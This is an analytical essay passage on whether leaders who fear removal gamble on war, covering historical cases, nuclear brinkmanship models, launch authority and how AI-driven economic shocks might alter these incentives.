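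Most governments, including the United States under Franklin Roosevelt, got through the Depression without attacking anyone. Britain did so even though sailors of its Atlantic Fleet refused orders in September 1931 over announced pay cuts of up to a quarter. Ministers then limited the cuts to a tenth. Within a week Britain had also left the gold standard, which later allowed it to lower interest rates. The Labour cabinet had already broken up in August, and its members lost their jobs but were not imprisoned.

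Latin America is a better comparison because leaders there did face removal by force. In 1930 soldiers overthrew the governments of Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Bolivia. In July 1931 Chile's dictator, Carlos Ibáñez, resigned amid protests and went into exile. None of the five leaders had started a war to stay in power. Leaving turned out well for Ibáñez, whom Chileans elected president in 1952.

Two of their successors did risk war. In 1932 President Daniel Salamanca of Bolivia, whose country had defaulted on its debts, ordered the army to seize Paraguayan forts in the Chaco, a disputed plain. The resulting war killed tens of thousands of people. That same year, President Luis Sánchez Cerro of Peru supported a group of Peruvians who had seized the town of Leticia from Colombia. His army had put down a bloody uprising at home a few weeks earlier. He also knew what could happen to him if he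 lost power, because the president he had overthrown had died in custody that February.

Both conflicts look like attempts to divert attention from trouble at home, though Bolivia and Peru had older claims to the land. Neither conflict kept its leader in power. Bolivian officers deposed Salamanca during the war, and an assassin killed Sánchez Cerro in 1933. Two conflicts among seven endangered leaders is a high proportion, but these are well-known cases rather than a complete count. They do show that the same slump in the same region led some threatened leaders to fight, while more fell without fighting.

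### Indonesia, 1998

Suharto had ruled Indonesia for three decades when the Asian financial crisis reached it in 1997. At its lowest point, the currency had lost more than four-fifths of its value, and output fell by about 13 per cent in 1998. That May, soldiers or police shot dead four students at a protest in Jakarta, riots killed more than a thousand people, and students occupied the parliament. Suharto had a large army, and a collapse like this might push a ruler to gamble on war.

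Suharto resigned on 21 May 1998, after fourteen ministers refused to serve in a new cabinet and the speaker of parliament, normally an ally, called on him to go. A foreign war would not have removed the students occupying the parliament building, and it would have endangered the international loans on which the country depended. Indonesia had a dispute with Malaysia over two small islands, but the two governments had already agreed to take it to the International Court of Justice.

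Suharto could also expect to survive his retirement. General Wiranto, the head of the armed forces, publicly promised to protect him and his family. This promise was more believable than the generals' promise in the earlier example because Wiranto's forces stayed in place under a new president who had been Suharto's deputy. Prosecutors charged Suharto with corruption in 2000, but a court found him too ill to stand trial, and he died in Jakarta in 2008.

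### Why famous wars mislead

Historians have written far more about the Falklands War than about Ibáñez's resignation. Anyone who searches for desperate leaders only among well-known wars will miss those who resigned, fled or were overthrown without going to war.

Suppose that 100 leaders face forcible removal and 900 do not, and that six of the first group and 18 of the second start a war. A historian who studies only those 24 wars will find that leaders facing removal started a quarter of them. The historian won't learn that the other 94 endangered leaders kept the peace, or that danger tripled the rate of starting wars from 2 to 6 per cent, because both findings require counting the leaders who didn't start one.

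This may partly explain why case studies tend to support diversion while statistical studies give mixed results, a contrast that Zhang tries to explain differently. Researchers also choose cases for their importance. Goemans and Fey say they picked Germany because its gamble may have changed the course of history.

Successful gambles can be overlooked too. If Britain had accepted the loss of the Falklands, the invasion might now be as obscure as India's seizure of Goa from Portugal in 1961, which Argentina's junta took as a precedent. Victors also tend to keep their archives closed. Much of the evidence about Germany and Argentina comes from official inquiries that followed defeat, so historians know most about the gambles that failed.

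Researchers can reduce the problem by following a single conflict through quiet months as well as violent ones. In a new study of eastern Ukraine, described by the University of Chicago Harris School, Austin Wright, Konstantin Sonin and colleagues found that leaders facing threats to their authority do escalate violence abroad. Their result contrasts with Fravel's, although escalating an existing conflict is a smaller step than starting one.

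| Case | Was forcible removal likely? | Do records show the leader reasoning from it? | Did the leader know it risked a large war? | Does another explanation fit as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1917 | Yes, if peace brought no gains | Partly; clearest in the debate on war aims | Yes | Partly; a losing state might gamble anyway |
| Argentina, 1982 | Yes, by fellow officers; punishment disputed | Disputed | Disputed in March; yes by late April | Yes; the navy's ambitions and doubts that Britain would fight |
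| Greece, 1974 | Yes | No clear record | Partly; expected Washington to restrain Turkey | Yes; the quarrel with Makarios |
| Turkey, 1974 | No clear sign | No | Yes | Yes, and better; the coup in Cyprus |
| Uganda, 1978 | Yes; mutiny under way | No; Amin may not have ordered the attack | Unclear | Yes; loss of control over the army |
| Japan, 1931 | Yes for ministers, who did not order the attack | No | Ministers feared one | Yes, and better; officers' aims in Manchuria |
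| Bolivia and Peru, 1932 | Yes | No clear record | Unclear | Yes; old territorial claims |
| Chile, 1931 | Yes | Resigned; no war | No war | No war to explain |
| Indonesia, 1998 | Yes | Resigned; no war | No war | No war to explain |

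## How nuclear weapons change the gamble

Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons. Fear of a nuclear reply seems to have played little part in its decision, and few people believed that Britain would use such a weapon over the islands. A nuclear threat is even harder to believe when both sides have the weapons, because carrying it out would probably destroy the government that made it. Leaders still have reason to be afraid, since a war could turn nuclear even if nobody wants it to.

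### A contest over shared risk

The American strategist Thomas Schelling explained how nuclear-armed states can use brinkmanship to put pressure on each other without threatening a suicidal attack. Either state can take a step that makes an accidental nuclear war more likely, such as moving troops to a border or starting a limited war. Both then share the danger, and each hopes the other will back down first.

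*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) compares brinkmanship to an auction in which states bid with risk instead of money. The risk of nuclear war grows as the crisis continues, and the state willing to tolerate more risk wins. If state A will hold out until the risk reaches 10 per cent but state B gives up at 4 per cent, A wins after both have run a 4 per cent risk of nuclear war.

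If B knew that A would hold out longer, B would give way at once. Crises therefore happen when each side thinks it may be the more determined. Even then, states usually stop well short of the highest risk they would accept. In one version of Powell's model, a state that would accept a 10 per cent risk to be sure of winning runs a risk of about 1.5 per cent, because holding out longer adds danger without guaranteeing that the other side will back down.

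### What a threatened leader would risk

A leader who fears removal has a personal stake in the crisis as well. As an illustration, let keeping office be worth 1 to the leader, losing it 0, and nuclear war −K. The leader's chance of keeping office is q_P in peace and q_W in a conflict that stays non-nuclear. If the conflict carries a risk r of nuclear war, it is worth

(1 − r) × q_W − r × K

to the leader, while peace is worth q_P. Setting the two equal gives the largest risk the leader will accept:

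r* = (q_W − q_P)/(q_W + K)

Suppose a ruler has a 10 per cent chance of surviving in peace. A conflict is equally likely to end in victory, which would raise that chance to 60 per cent, or defeat, which would cut it to 1 per cent. The average of these two chances, q_W, is 0.305.

| K | How bad nuclear war is for the ruler | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No worse than losing office | 67% |
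| 1 | As far below losing office as losing office is below keeping it | 16% |
| 5 | Five times as far below | 4% |

A K of zero describes the most extreme case of truncated punishment, a ruler who expects to die anyway and cares about nothing else. Most rulers have more to lose, so their K is higher. But even a 4 per cent risk of nuclear war is alarming for one person to accept to stay in office.

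Leaders who are safer, or who have less to fear from losing office, accept much less nuclear risk. With K at 5, a leader whose chance of survival would rise only from 80 to 85 per cent would accept a risk of just under 1 per cent. The prime minister in the earlier example, who had a quiet retirement to lose, would accept none, because peace was the better choice even without nuclear danger.

The formula matches Powell's measure of a state's resolve, except that the leader's survival replaces the disputed prize. Trouble at home can therefore make a government more determined than the dispute itself would justify. A rival that knew this might give way or avoid the quarrel, but plots against a ruler are usually secret. The rival may not discover how desperate the ruler is until both countries have run a serious risk.

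### Large wars and small ones

Some scholars think nuclear danger rules such gambles out. They argue that no leader can know whether a border raid carries a nuclear risk of 1 per cent or 10, so it is sensible not to start one. Others think nuclear danger rules out large wars but makes small ones more tempting, because each side expects the other to avoid escalating. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox.

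*Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) gives the paradox a formal basis. In its model, using more force makes a state more likely to win but also makes nuclear war more likely. When the nuclear risk rises steeply with the amount of force, highly violent conflicts become less likely, but conflicts at lower levels of violence become more likely.

Suppose the ruler in the example is weighing an invasion against a border raid. The invasion offers the same 30.5 per cent chance of survival as before, with a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. The raid offers only a 20 per cent chance of survival, but the nuclear risk is 0.5 per cent. The value of each choice depends on K.

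| K | Peace | Raid | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −1.21 |

The ruler invades if K is 0 or 1, raids if it is 5 and keeps the peace if it is 30, so both groups of scholars could be right about different leaders. The ruler could also misjudge the risk. If K is 5, a raid is worse than peace when its true nuclear risk exceeds about 2 per cent, and nobody can measure such a risk well enough to distinguish 0.5 per cent from 2 per cent.

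A limited attack also has to achieve something. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), a state that wants to coerce a nuclear-armed rival with conventional threats needs, among other things, an operation that can succeed without escalating further than it wants. A bankrupt government with a neglected army may be unable to mount such an operation. It can still test missiles or put its forces on alert. These cost less than a raid and may impress the public, but probably not generals who know the state of the army.

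Using less force isn't always safer. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025), the danger of a nuclear accident grows with the length of a war, and evenly matched armies fight longest. If the defender's chance of winning is p, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

where n is the rate of nuclear accidents and α sets how quickly wars end by ordinary means. With n at 0.01 a month and α at 0.1, a war between equals lasts 2.4 months on average and has a 2.4 per cent chance of turning nuclear. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the war lasts less than a month on average and the nuclear risk is 0.9 per cent.

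A government that fears nuclear war may therefore prefer a fast, overwhelming attack to a cautious one. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully, and why India acted decisively in Kashmir in 2019. The model leaves out the possibility that a large first attack itself raises the nuclear risk. If Schram is right that the risk grows the longer a confrontation lasts, nuclear weapons are a particular problem for rulers who fight to stay in power, since a long, limited confrontation suits them at home.

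All of this applies when the other side, or an ally willing to fight for it, has nuclear weapons. When a weaker neighbour has neither nuclear weapons nor such an ally, a nuclear-armed government can attack it with much less fear of nuclear war, and the attacker's own weapons may keep outsiders from intervening.

### Whether AI could remove the danger of retaliation

A nuclear-armed ruler would have less to fear from a gamble on war if AI could destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or shoot them all down afterwards. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon explains why he doubts that AI of any level could do either, from current systems to ones far more capable than people.

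To disarm a well-prepared enemy, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse them under real conditions. AI could improve the search, but the defender could add decoys and move its weapons at random. A cyberattack on the defender's command system might work only for a while. The defender could also isolate its computers from outside networks and send orders using random codes printed on paper, which don't depend on a mathematical problem that an AI might solve.

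Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a nuclear weapon doesn't have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel long distances, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle a small bomb into an enemy city, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

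Fearon concludes that a country with advanced AI and a booming economy still couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed state, even one as poor as North Korea. He says nuclear weapons turn conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions in risk, which favor the side that cares more.

Even a partly effective defence could make a ruler bolder. In the example, a shield that prevented 80 per cent of the expected damage would cut K from 5 to 1 and raise the acceptable risk from 4 to 16 per cent. In his 2003 article, Powell found that unless missile defence was extremely effective, it would probably make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, because the United States would take greater risks in a crisis.

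Leaders might also act on a mistaken belief about AI. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe, and Miles Brundage warns that a state that thinks a rival is close to neutralising its weapons may feel it has to strike first. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but takes seriously the danger that each side will fear one during a crisis. Countermeasures such as new submarines also cost money, so a government that had lost a third of its revenue might have to leave its weapons exposed, and would then have more reason to launch them early.

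### Nuclear-armed governments in trouble at home

China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution when its troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island in March 1969. China had a few nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had thousands. Mao Zedong used the clash to rally the country, but he was in no evident danger of removal. He also had reason to deter a Soviet attack, since Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. China soon agreed to talks, and its leaders left Beijing in October for fear of a surprise attack. The episode shows that a state can start a small fight with a far stronger nuclear power, and that the danger can quickly outgrow the original dispute.

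US President Richard Nixon faced calls for impeachment in October 1973 after ordering the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Days later, the United States put its forces around the world on higher alert to warn the Soviet Union against sending troops into the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Nixon's advisers decided on the alert at a late-night meeting he didn't attend, after the Soviet leader threatened to act alone, but reporters immediately asked whether Nixon was trying to distract the public. Nixon resigned in August 1974, when Congress was about to remove him. His successor pardoned him a month later, so he faced no trial.

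South Africa's white minority government had built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk, who took office in 1989, had them dismantled before he negotiated an end to white rule. He didn't use them to hold on to power or to bargain for better terms. Foreign threats had faded, because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, and some officials probably didn't want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. De Klerk could also lose power safely, and he went on to serve as a deputy president under Nelson Mandela.

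The Soviet Union is a harder test, because its economy was collapsing and its leader faced removal by force. In August 1991 senior officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed within three days, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. Neither Gorbachev nor the plotters started a war abroad. A foreign war would have done little to stop the republics from leaving, and many soldiers did not want to fight even their fellow citizens.

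Pakistan and India both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers posing as local militants had occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought to retake them but did not send its forces across the line. The war killed hundreds of soldiers on each side and is the clearest example of a limited military gamble by one nuclear-armed state against another.

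The Kargil War of 1999 is a poor example of a leader gambling for office. Pakistan's generals planned the operation, and they had an old grievance over a glacier that India had seized in 1984. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif had a large parliamentary majority, and accounts differ on how much he knew. He agreed to withdraw that July under American pressure. The army chief, Pervez Musharraf, overthrew him in October, and Sharif went into exile the following year. Retreating from a nuclear crisis may have lost him his job, but he survived and later became prime minister again.

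Vladimir Putin seemed secure at home when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so desperation doesn't explain the war. Russia's nuclear weapons helped keep Western troops out of it. In September 2022, with his army losing ground, Putin threatened to use every available weapon and said this was "not a bluff". But Russia abandoned the city of Kherson in November without using a nuclear weapon. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group mutinied and sent an armed column towards Moscow. The mutiny ended after about a day, when Putin made a deal with Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, so Putin had little time to try anything abroad.

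North Korea has combined poverty, one-man rule and nuclear weapons since its first nuclear test in 2006. In 2010, the ailing Kim Jong Il was preparing his son to succeed him. An international investigation found that North Korea sank a South Korean warship that year, killing 46 sailors, which North Korea denied. That November it shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. Some analysts suspect that the regime wanted to build up the heir's reputation with the army, but the two countries had already been clashing at sea for years. The attacks fit the idea of limited violence below the nuclear threshold, and neither led to a large war.

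None of these eight episodes, counting Nixon's two years separately, led to nuclear war, but eight are too few to show whether the danger was small or serious. If each had carried a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, all eight would have passed without one 92 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent each, all eight would have passed safely 43 per cent of the time.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists other difficulties, including deciding which cases to study and estimating what would have happened without nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear nuclear war most may stay out of crises altogether, so the crises that happen overrepresent leaders who fear it less. Few of the cases really test how a desperate ruler behaves. Gorbachev in 1991 and Putin in 2023 faced the most obvious danger from armed men at home, and both episodes ended within days.

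### Why personalist rulers want the bomb

*Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) argues that personalist dictators are especially likely to see nuclear weapons as a way to protect their own regimes. Such a ruler needs protection from foreign enemies, but a strong army could overthrow him. A nuclear programme depends largely on scientists, who are less able to stage a coup. The ruler also has few colleagues who can object to the expense or to foreign sanctions.

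In an earlier draft covering 1946 to 2009, Way and Weeks (2012) found that personalist regimes had about five or six times the odds of other regimes of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, depending on which list of programmes they used. Part of this gap could come from badly run programmes that drag on for decades. A separate test counted only the start of programmes, and in one version personalist regimes were about 2.5 times as likely to start one. That test is more relevant to what rulers want, but its results are less certain because it rests on only 15 to 17 programmes.

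Nuclear weapons are hard to build. Sagan (2018) describes a Libyan programme that bought the wrong parts and left smuggled centrifuges in their packing crates. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018) recounts that, under most theories, North Korea was also unlikely to succeed. A ruler whose revenue has just collapsed is unlikely to build a bomb in time to save himself, so the danger comes mainly from rulers who already have one.

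For those rulers, nuclear weapons protect against invasion but not against a coup. Fearon suggests that Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, which gives him the advantage in a contest over who will accept the greater risk of war. The Wilson Center notes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost their regimes and their lives, a description that fits Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. A ruler who feels safe from foreign attack has one less reason to start a war, but that safety could also encourage him to provoke his neighbours.

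Sagan goes further and argues that personalist dictators are more likely than other leaders to use nuclear weapons. This is plausible because such dictators receive poor advice, but the historical record can't confirm it. Harry Truman, an elected president, is the only leader who has used nuclear weapons in war. Sagan treats Stalin's last years as the only earlier case of a nuclear-armed personalist ruler, but Way and Weeks also classify Mao as one, and he had the bomb for twelve years without using it.

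Accidents may be a greater danger under such rulers. Sagan points out that North Korea has old radars and no warning satellites to check them against, and that an officer who admits to a mistake may face execution. North Korea's stated policy is to strike first if an American attack looks imminent. According to Defense Priorities, a think tank, small nuclear states generally have reason to strike early and massively, before an enemy can destroy their weapons. A limited provocation that might be fairly safe between two well-informed governments could be much more dangerous if it involved North Korea.

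### Who can refuse to launch

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, although officers have a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the power to launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command and provides for an automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. Pakistan gives the decision to a committee of ministers and officers, in which the army has great influence.

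The rules for authorising a nuclear launch may not hold in a crisis. During Nixon's last weeks in office, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House, which the law didn't require. During the 1991 Soviet coup, Gorbachev lost control of the briefcase he would have used to authorise a launch, and three service chiefs reportedly agreed not to obey a nuclear order from the plotters.

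Nobody knows whether such resistance would work. As far as historians can tell, no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so no officer has had to refuse such an order. The famous acts of restraint didn't require officers to disobey their country's leader. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm.

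Sagan wants the United States to encourage commanders in personalist dictatorships to refuse orders to use nuclear weapons, by promising not to punish anyone who refuses. He also wants it to threaten dictators personally instead of their subjects. The threat should deter a ruler who expects to survive in peace. It adds little against a ruler who already expects to die, whose K is close to zero, so the promise to officers matters more in that case. An officer would still have to believe the promise and survive the ruler's anger long enough to benefit from it.

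A ruler who expected officers to refuse a launch order might want machines to carry it out. AI Frontiers considers it very unlikely that any government will let AI decide on a launch, because leaders want to keep that decision for themselves. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI should never have that power, and American law calls for a human in the loop. But a ruler could keep the decision and automate the steps after it, which would remove the people who might refuse. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes positive control, which ensures that weapons work when the proper authority orders their use, from negative control, which prevents their use at any other time, but neither protects against a desperate ruler who is the proper authority.

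Time pressure also makes officers less likely to refuse a ruler's order. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of attack and decide how to respond, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could leave them less than ten. An officer who doubts the order needs some of those minutes to find out whether the attack is real.

### When a state loses control of its weapons

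A nuclear-armed government can also fall without gambling on war, and leave it unclear who controls its weapons. The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 warheads when it broke up, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan became independent with long-range nuclear missiles on their territory. Moscow kept the launch codes. The short-range weapons were back in Russia by mid-1992, and the last long-range warheads left the other three countries by the end of 1996. The United States helped pay for the work.

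No theft of a Soviet warhead has been confirmed, but nuclear material was less secure. In 1992 an engineer at a plant near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, because inflation had made his salary almost worthless. Police caught him before he could sell it. Two years later, American specialists flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's agreement.

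An AI economic shock could create the same problem if a government stopped paying guards and technicians. A country's break-up is more dangerous than an ordinary coup because rival groups may each seize some of the weapons, and foreign forces may rush in to secure the rest. The Soviet break-up went well partly because Russia remained intact, the new governments were willing to negotiate, and the military mostly kept its discipline. A country that fell into civil war might have none of these advantages.

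Way and Weeks argue that outsiders hesitate to undermine a nuclear-armed regime for fear that its weapons will end up with a rogue faction or terrorists. The same fear gives foreign governments a reason to lend money or send food before the regime collapses. A nuclear-armed ruler who is running out of money may therefore find it easier than other rulers to get help without fighting, but could also exaggerate how close the regime is to collapse to get more.

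## How shocks caused by AI differ from those in the models

Much of the published work on AI and war is about countries that fear a rival will overtake them, with less attention to leaders who fear losing office. One exception is *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of the American think tank RAND published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025. One of the six ways is diversionary war, in which AI causes economic and social upheaval and leaders turn to aggression abroad to deflect the public's frustration. The others are shifts in power that give states new chances to attack, preventive wars, weapons that make fighting cheaper, accidents, and bad advice from AI.

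The four researchers think none of these is likely to lead directly to a major war, because leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further. This is probably right for most governments, but few institutions constrain a personalist ruler, and many possible targets have no nuclear protection.

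### What Roosevelt's example can show

Franklin Roosevelt managed an economic crisis peacefully, but his case is weak evidence about how rulers who fear a coup would act. About a quarter of American workers had no job when he took office in March 1933, and he responded with relief payments, public works and bank reform. The worst he could expect was to lose the 1936 election, and Chiozza and Goemans's theory predicts peace from a leader in that position.

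Herbert Hoover is a better test than Roosevelt because he was the president voters blamed for the Depression. In July 1932 his army drove thousands of unemployed veterans out of their camps in Washington, and four months later he lost the election heavily. He started no war to save himself, and he was withdrawing marines from Nicaragua at the time. His case counts slightly against the finding that American presidents start more conflicts after a first-term recession, but he too faced nothing worse than a quiet retirement if he lost.

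The five Latin American leaders who fell in 1930 and 1931 without starting a war support the RAND researchers' conclusion better than Roosevelt does. Even the two successors who risked war did not start one that was major by great-power standards.

### Why small wars matter

A small war can grow if larger countries join in. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, estimate this danger by multiplying four things: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often efforts to calm the crisis fail. Suppose, for illustration, that great powers take opposite sides in 20 per cent of small wars, that dangerous pressure follows in 25 per cent of those, and that diplomacy then fails 5 per cent of the time. The chance that a given small war leads to a great-power war is

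0.20 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.25%

or one in 400.

During the Cold War, none of the dozens of such conflicts led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to crisis management rather than to low danger. The record is consistent with their explanation. If there had been 40 such conflicts, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to a superpower war, there would still have been a 45 per cent chance that none did.

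They also suggest that AI surveillance could keep personalist regimes in power and that such regimes start more disputes, though the second claim relies on Weeks's work and isn't new evidence. If Weeks is right, surveillance increases the danger of war by preserving these regimes. But if Goemans is right that fear of removal leads rulers to risk war, surveillance that makes a ruler safer could reduce that danger.

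### A sudden drop or a long slide

The generals in the earlier example struck because they expected the ruler to recover. If a country has permanently lost its export work to AI, the ruler won't recover, and the promise to share becomes believable. If revenue settles at 70 a year instead of 100 and a coup always has a 0.6 chance of success, the ruler can pay the generals 42, the same amount they would expect to gain from a coup, and keep 28. A sudden, permanent loss may therefore be less likely to cause a coup than a temporary one.

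AI could also cause a long slide, because the systems keep improving and can take over work that was safe a year earlier. A ruler who expects to grow weaker has a reason to act first. Suppose the two sides again divide 100 a year for five years, but now a coup has no chance this year and a 0.6 chance from next year on. If the ruler waits, the generals can demand 60 in each of the last four years. The ruler keeps all of this year's money and 40 a year after that, a total of

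100 + 4 × 40 = 260

A purge with a 0.6 chance of permanently removing the generals is worth 0.6 × 500 = 300, so the ruler attempts it. The generals would promise to ask for less later, but the ruler has no way to make them keep that promise.

This reverses the generals' problem. It would probably lead to a purge first, though a ruler trying to survive could use a war for the same purpose.

When a loss is permanent, the ruler needs a war to win something that brings in money every year, such as a port or a gas field, because a short rally in support is not enough. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when low oil prices and debts from its war with Iran had left it short of money. Kuwait had oil and was one of Iraq's creditors. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out within seven months.

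A permanent shock makes a war fought for show less attractive and a war fought for revenue more attractive. Few poor states have a neighbour as rich and as weakly defended as Kuwait was in 1990, which limits how often wars for revenue can happen.

### When the neighbour is in trouble too

In Goemans and Fey's model, a secure leader can avert war by conceding enough to a desperate one, but that may be impossible if the same AI economic shock endangers both. Suppose each leader needs 0.45 of a disputed prize to stay in office. If the shock raises one leader's need to 0.55, their needs add up to exactly the whole prize, so a settlement can still keep both in office. If it raises both to 0.55, their needs add up to 1.10, and no settlement can keep both in office.

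India and Pakistan both sell software and office services abroad, though India sells far more. According to Kempkey and colleagues, great powers are backing them on opposite sides for the first time. A shock to both economies would be more worrying than a shock to two countries with no quarrel.

Economic trouble that hits both governments can also make war less likely. Two governments short of money both gain from lower defence spending and open trade, and China settled many of its border disputes when it needed calm. If both leaders want tension but don't need a victory, they could keep a public dispute going for years without a large battle, though a patrol could shoot at the wrong people and start a fight that neither leader wants.

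A worldwide shock could also distract the countries that normally keep a regional peace. In September 2023, Azerbaijan seized the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside its borders that ethnic Armenians controlled. Russia, Armenia's protector, was occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Kempkey and colleagues treat this distraction as what made the attack possible. Rich countries with millions of newly unemployed voters might have less money to lend to foreign rulers. On balance, a shock probably makes war more likely when it hits many countries at once, mainly because it weakens the lenders and protectors whose help makes war unnecessary.

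### Fear of falling behind

Models of insecure leaders usually hold the balance of power between the two states fixed, but AI could change that balance while it weakens the leader. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee based on a paper with Joel Predd, Mitre (2025) warned that a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks, could cause a war instead of deterring one. The danger depends on whether leaders believe the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage. Mitre also pointed out that in past military revolutions, adopting a technology well mattered more than inventing it. A government that can't pay its soldiers is unlikely to adopt new technology well, so an economic shock could cause military decline.

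Whether a state's decline leads to preventive war depends on how fast it declines. Suppose state A values each year nine-tenths as much as the year before, so owning a prize permanently is worth 10 times as much as owning it for one year. A has an even chance of winning a war for the prize, so war is worth 5 times as much as one year's ownership, ignoring the costs of fighting.

- If A's chance of winning will drop to 0.2 next year, waiting is worth at most 2.8, even if B hands over the whole of this year's prize. A attacks.
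- If A's chance falls by only 0.03 a year, waiting can be worth up to 5.23. B can keep A satisfied one year at a time.

In this example, the limit is a fall of between 5 and 6 percentage points a year.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence, or AI far better than people at most tasks, to arrive slowly, in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Some discoveries would take years to become useful weapons or products. No single moment would then justify an attack. Mazarr concedes that leaders might believe otherwise, and that belief would be enough to start a war.

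Contributors to Kreps and colleagues' volume disagree about whether a slower AI race is safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger comes from a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security to keep up. Both may be right, since their arguments concern different causes of war. A slow shift in power makes it easier to compensate the declining side, but it also gives both sides longer to misjudge each other's strength.

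An insecure ruler may care less about national decline than a secure one. Suppose A's ruler has only an even chance of surviving in office each year and cares about nothing that happens after losing it. Each year is then worth half as much to the ruler as the one before, and permanent ownership of the prize is worth only 2. Fighting now, with an even chance of winning the prize, is worth 1. Waiting can be worth 1.2, even if A's chance of winning a war is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.2, so the ruler prefers to take this year's concessions and leave the decline to a successor.

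That assumes the war wouldn't change how long the ruler lasts, which is what a gamble for resurrection is meant to change. But it gives historians one more way to separate the two motives, because preventive war makes most sense for a leader who expects to stay in power for a long time. Historians can also look at the target. A preventive attack has to weaken the rising rival, perhaps by destroying its data centres or chip factories, while a ruler who needs a quick success would look for a neighbour the army can beat.

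The two motives also call for different remedies. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival would gain less from attacking. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to spread out and protect their own. These measures could reduce the fear that drives preventive war, but they would do almost nothing to help a ruler who has not paid his soldiers.

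Mueller helped write both the Bulletin article and the proposal for resilience, and Mitre and Mazarr also work at RAND. Their judgments that AI needn't lead to war are therefore not independent of one another.

### Someone abroad to blame

A government has trouble convincingly blaming foreigners for an ordinary recession, but it can easily blame a handful of American or Chinese companies if their AI systems replace the country's office workers. It can tax those companies, ban their products or seize their local data centres, and may win public support without using military force.

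Earlier seizures of foreign companies had different results. Mexico took over foreign oil companies in 1938. The companies organised a boycott, and Britain and Mexico broke off relations, but nobody invaded. Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, and two years later Britain and the United States helped to overthrow its prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in 1956, and Britain, France and Israel attacked within months. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, stayed in power and became more popular. A ruler who seizes a data centre would probably expect Mexico's experience, but the outcome would also depend on how the company's home government responded.

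A government that blames AI companies for lost jobs will usually find it harder to justify attacking a neighbour. The country responsible for the losses is likely to be distant and far too strong to attack, while the weak neighbour had nothing to do with them. The government could still use an old territorial claim to justify an attack, as Argentina did. Blaming the neighbour would also be more plausible if it had taken the work or hosted the data centres.

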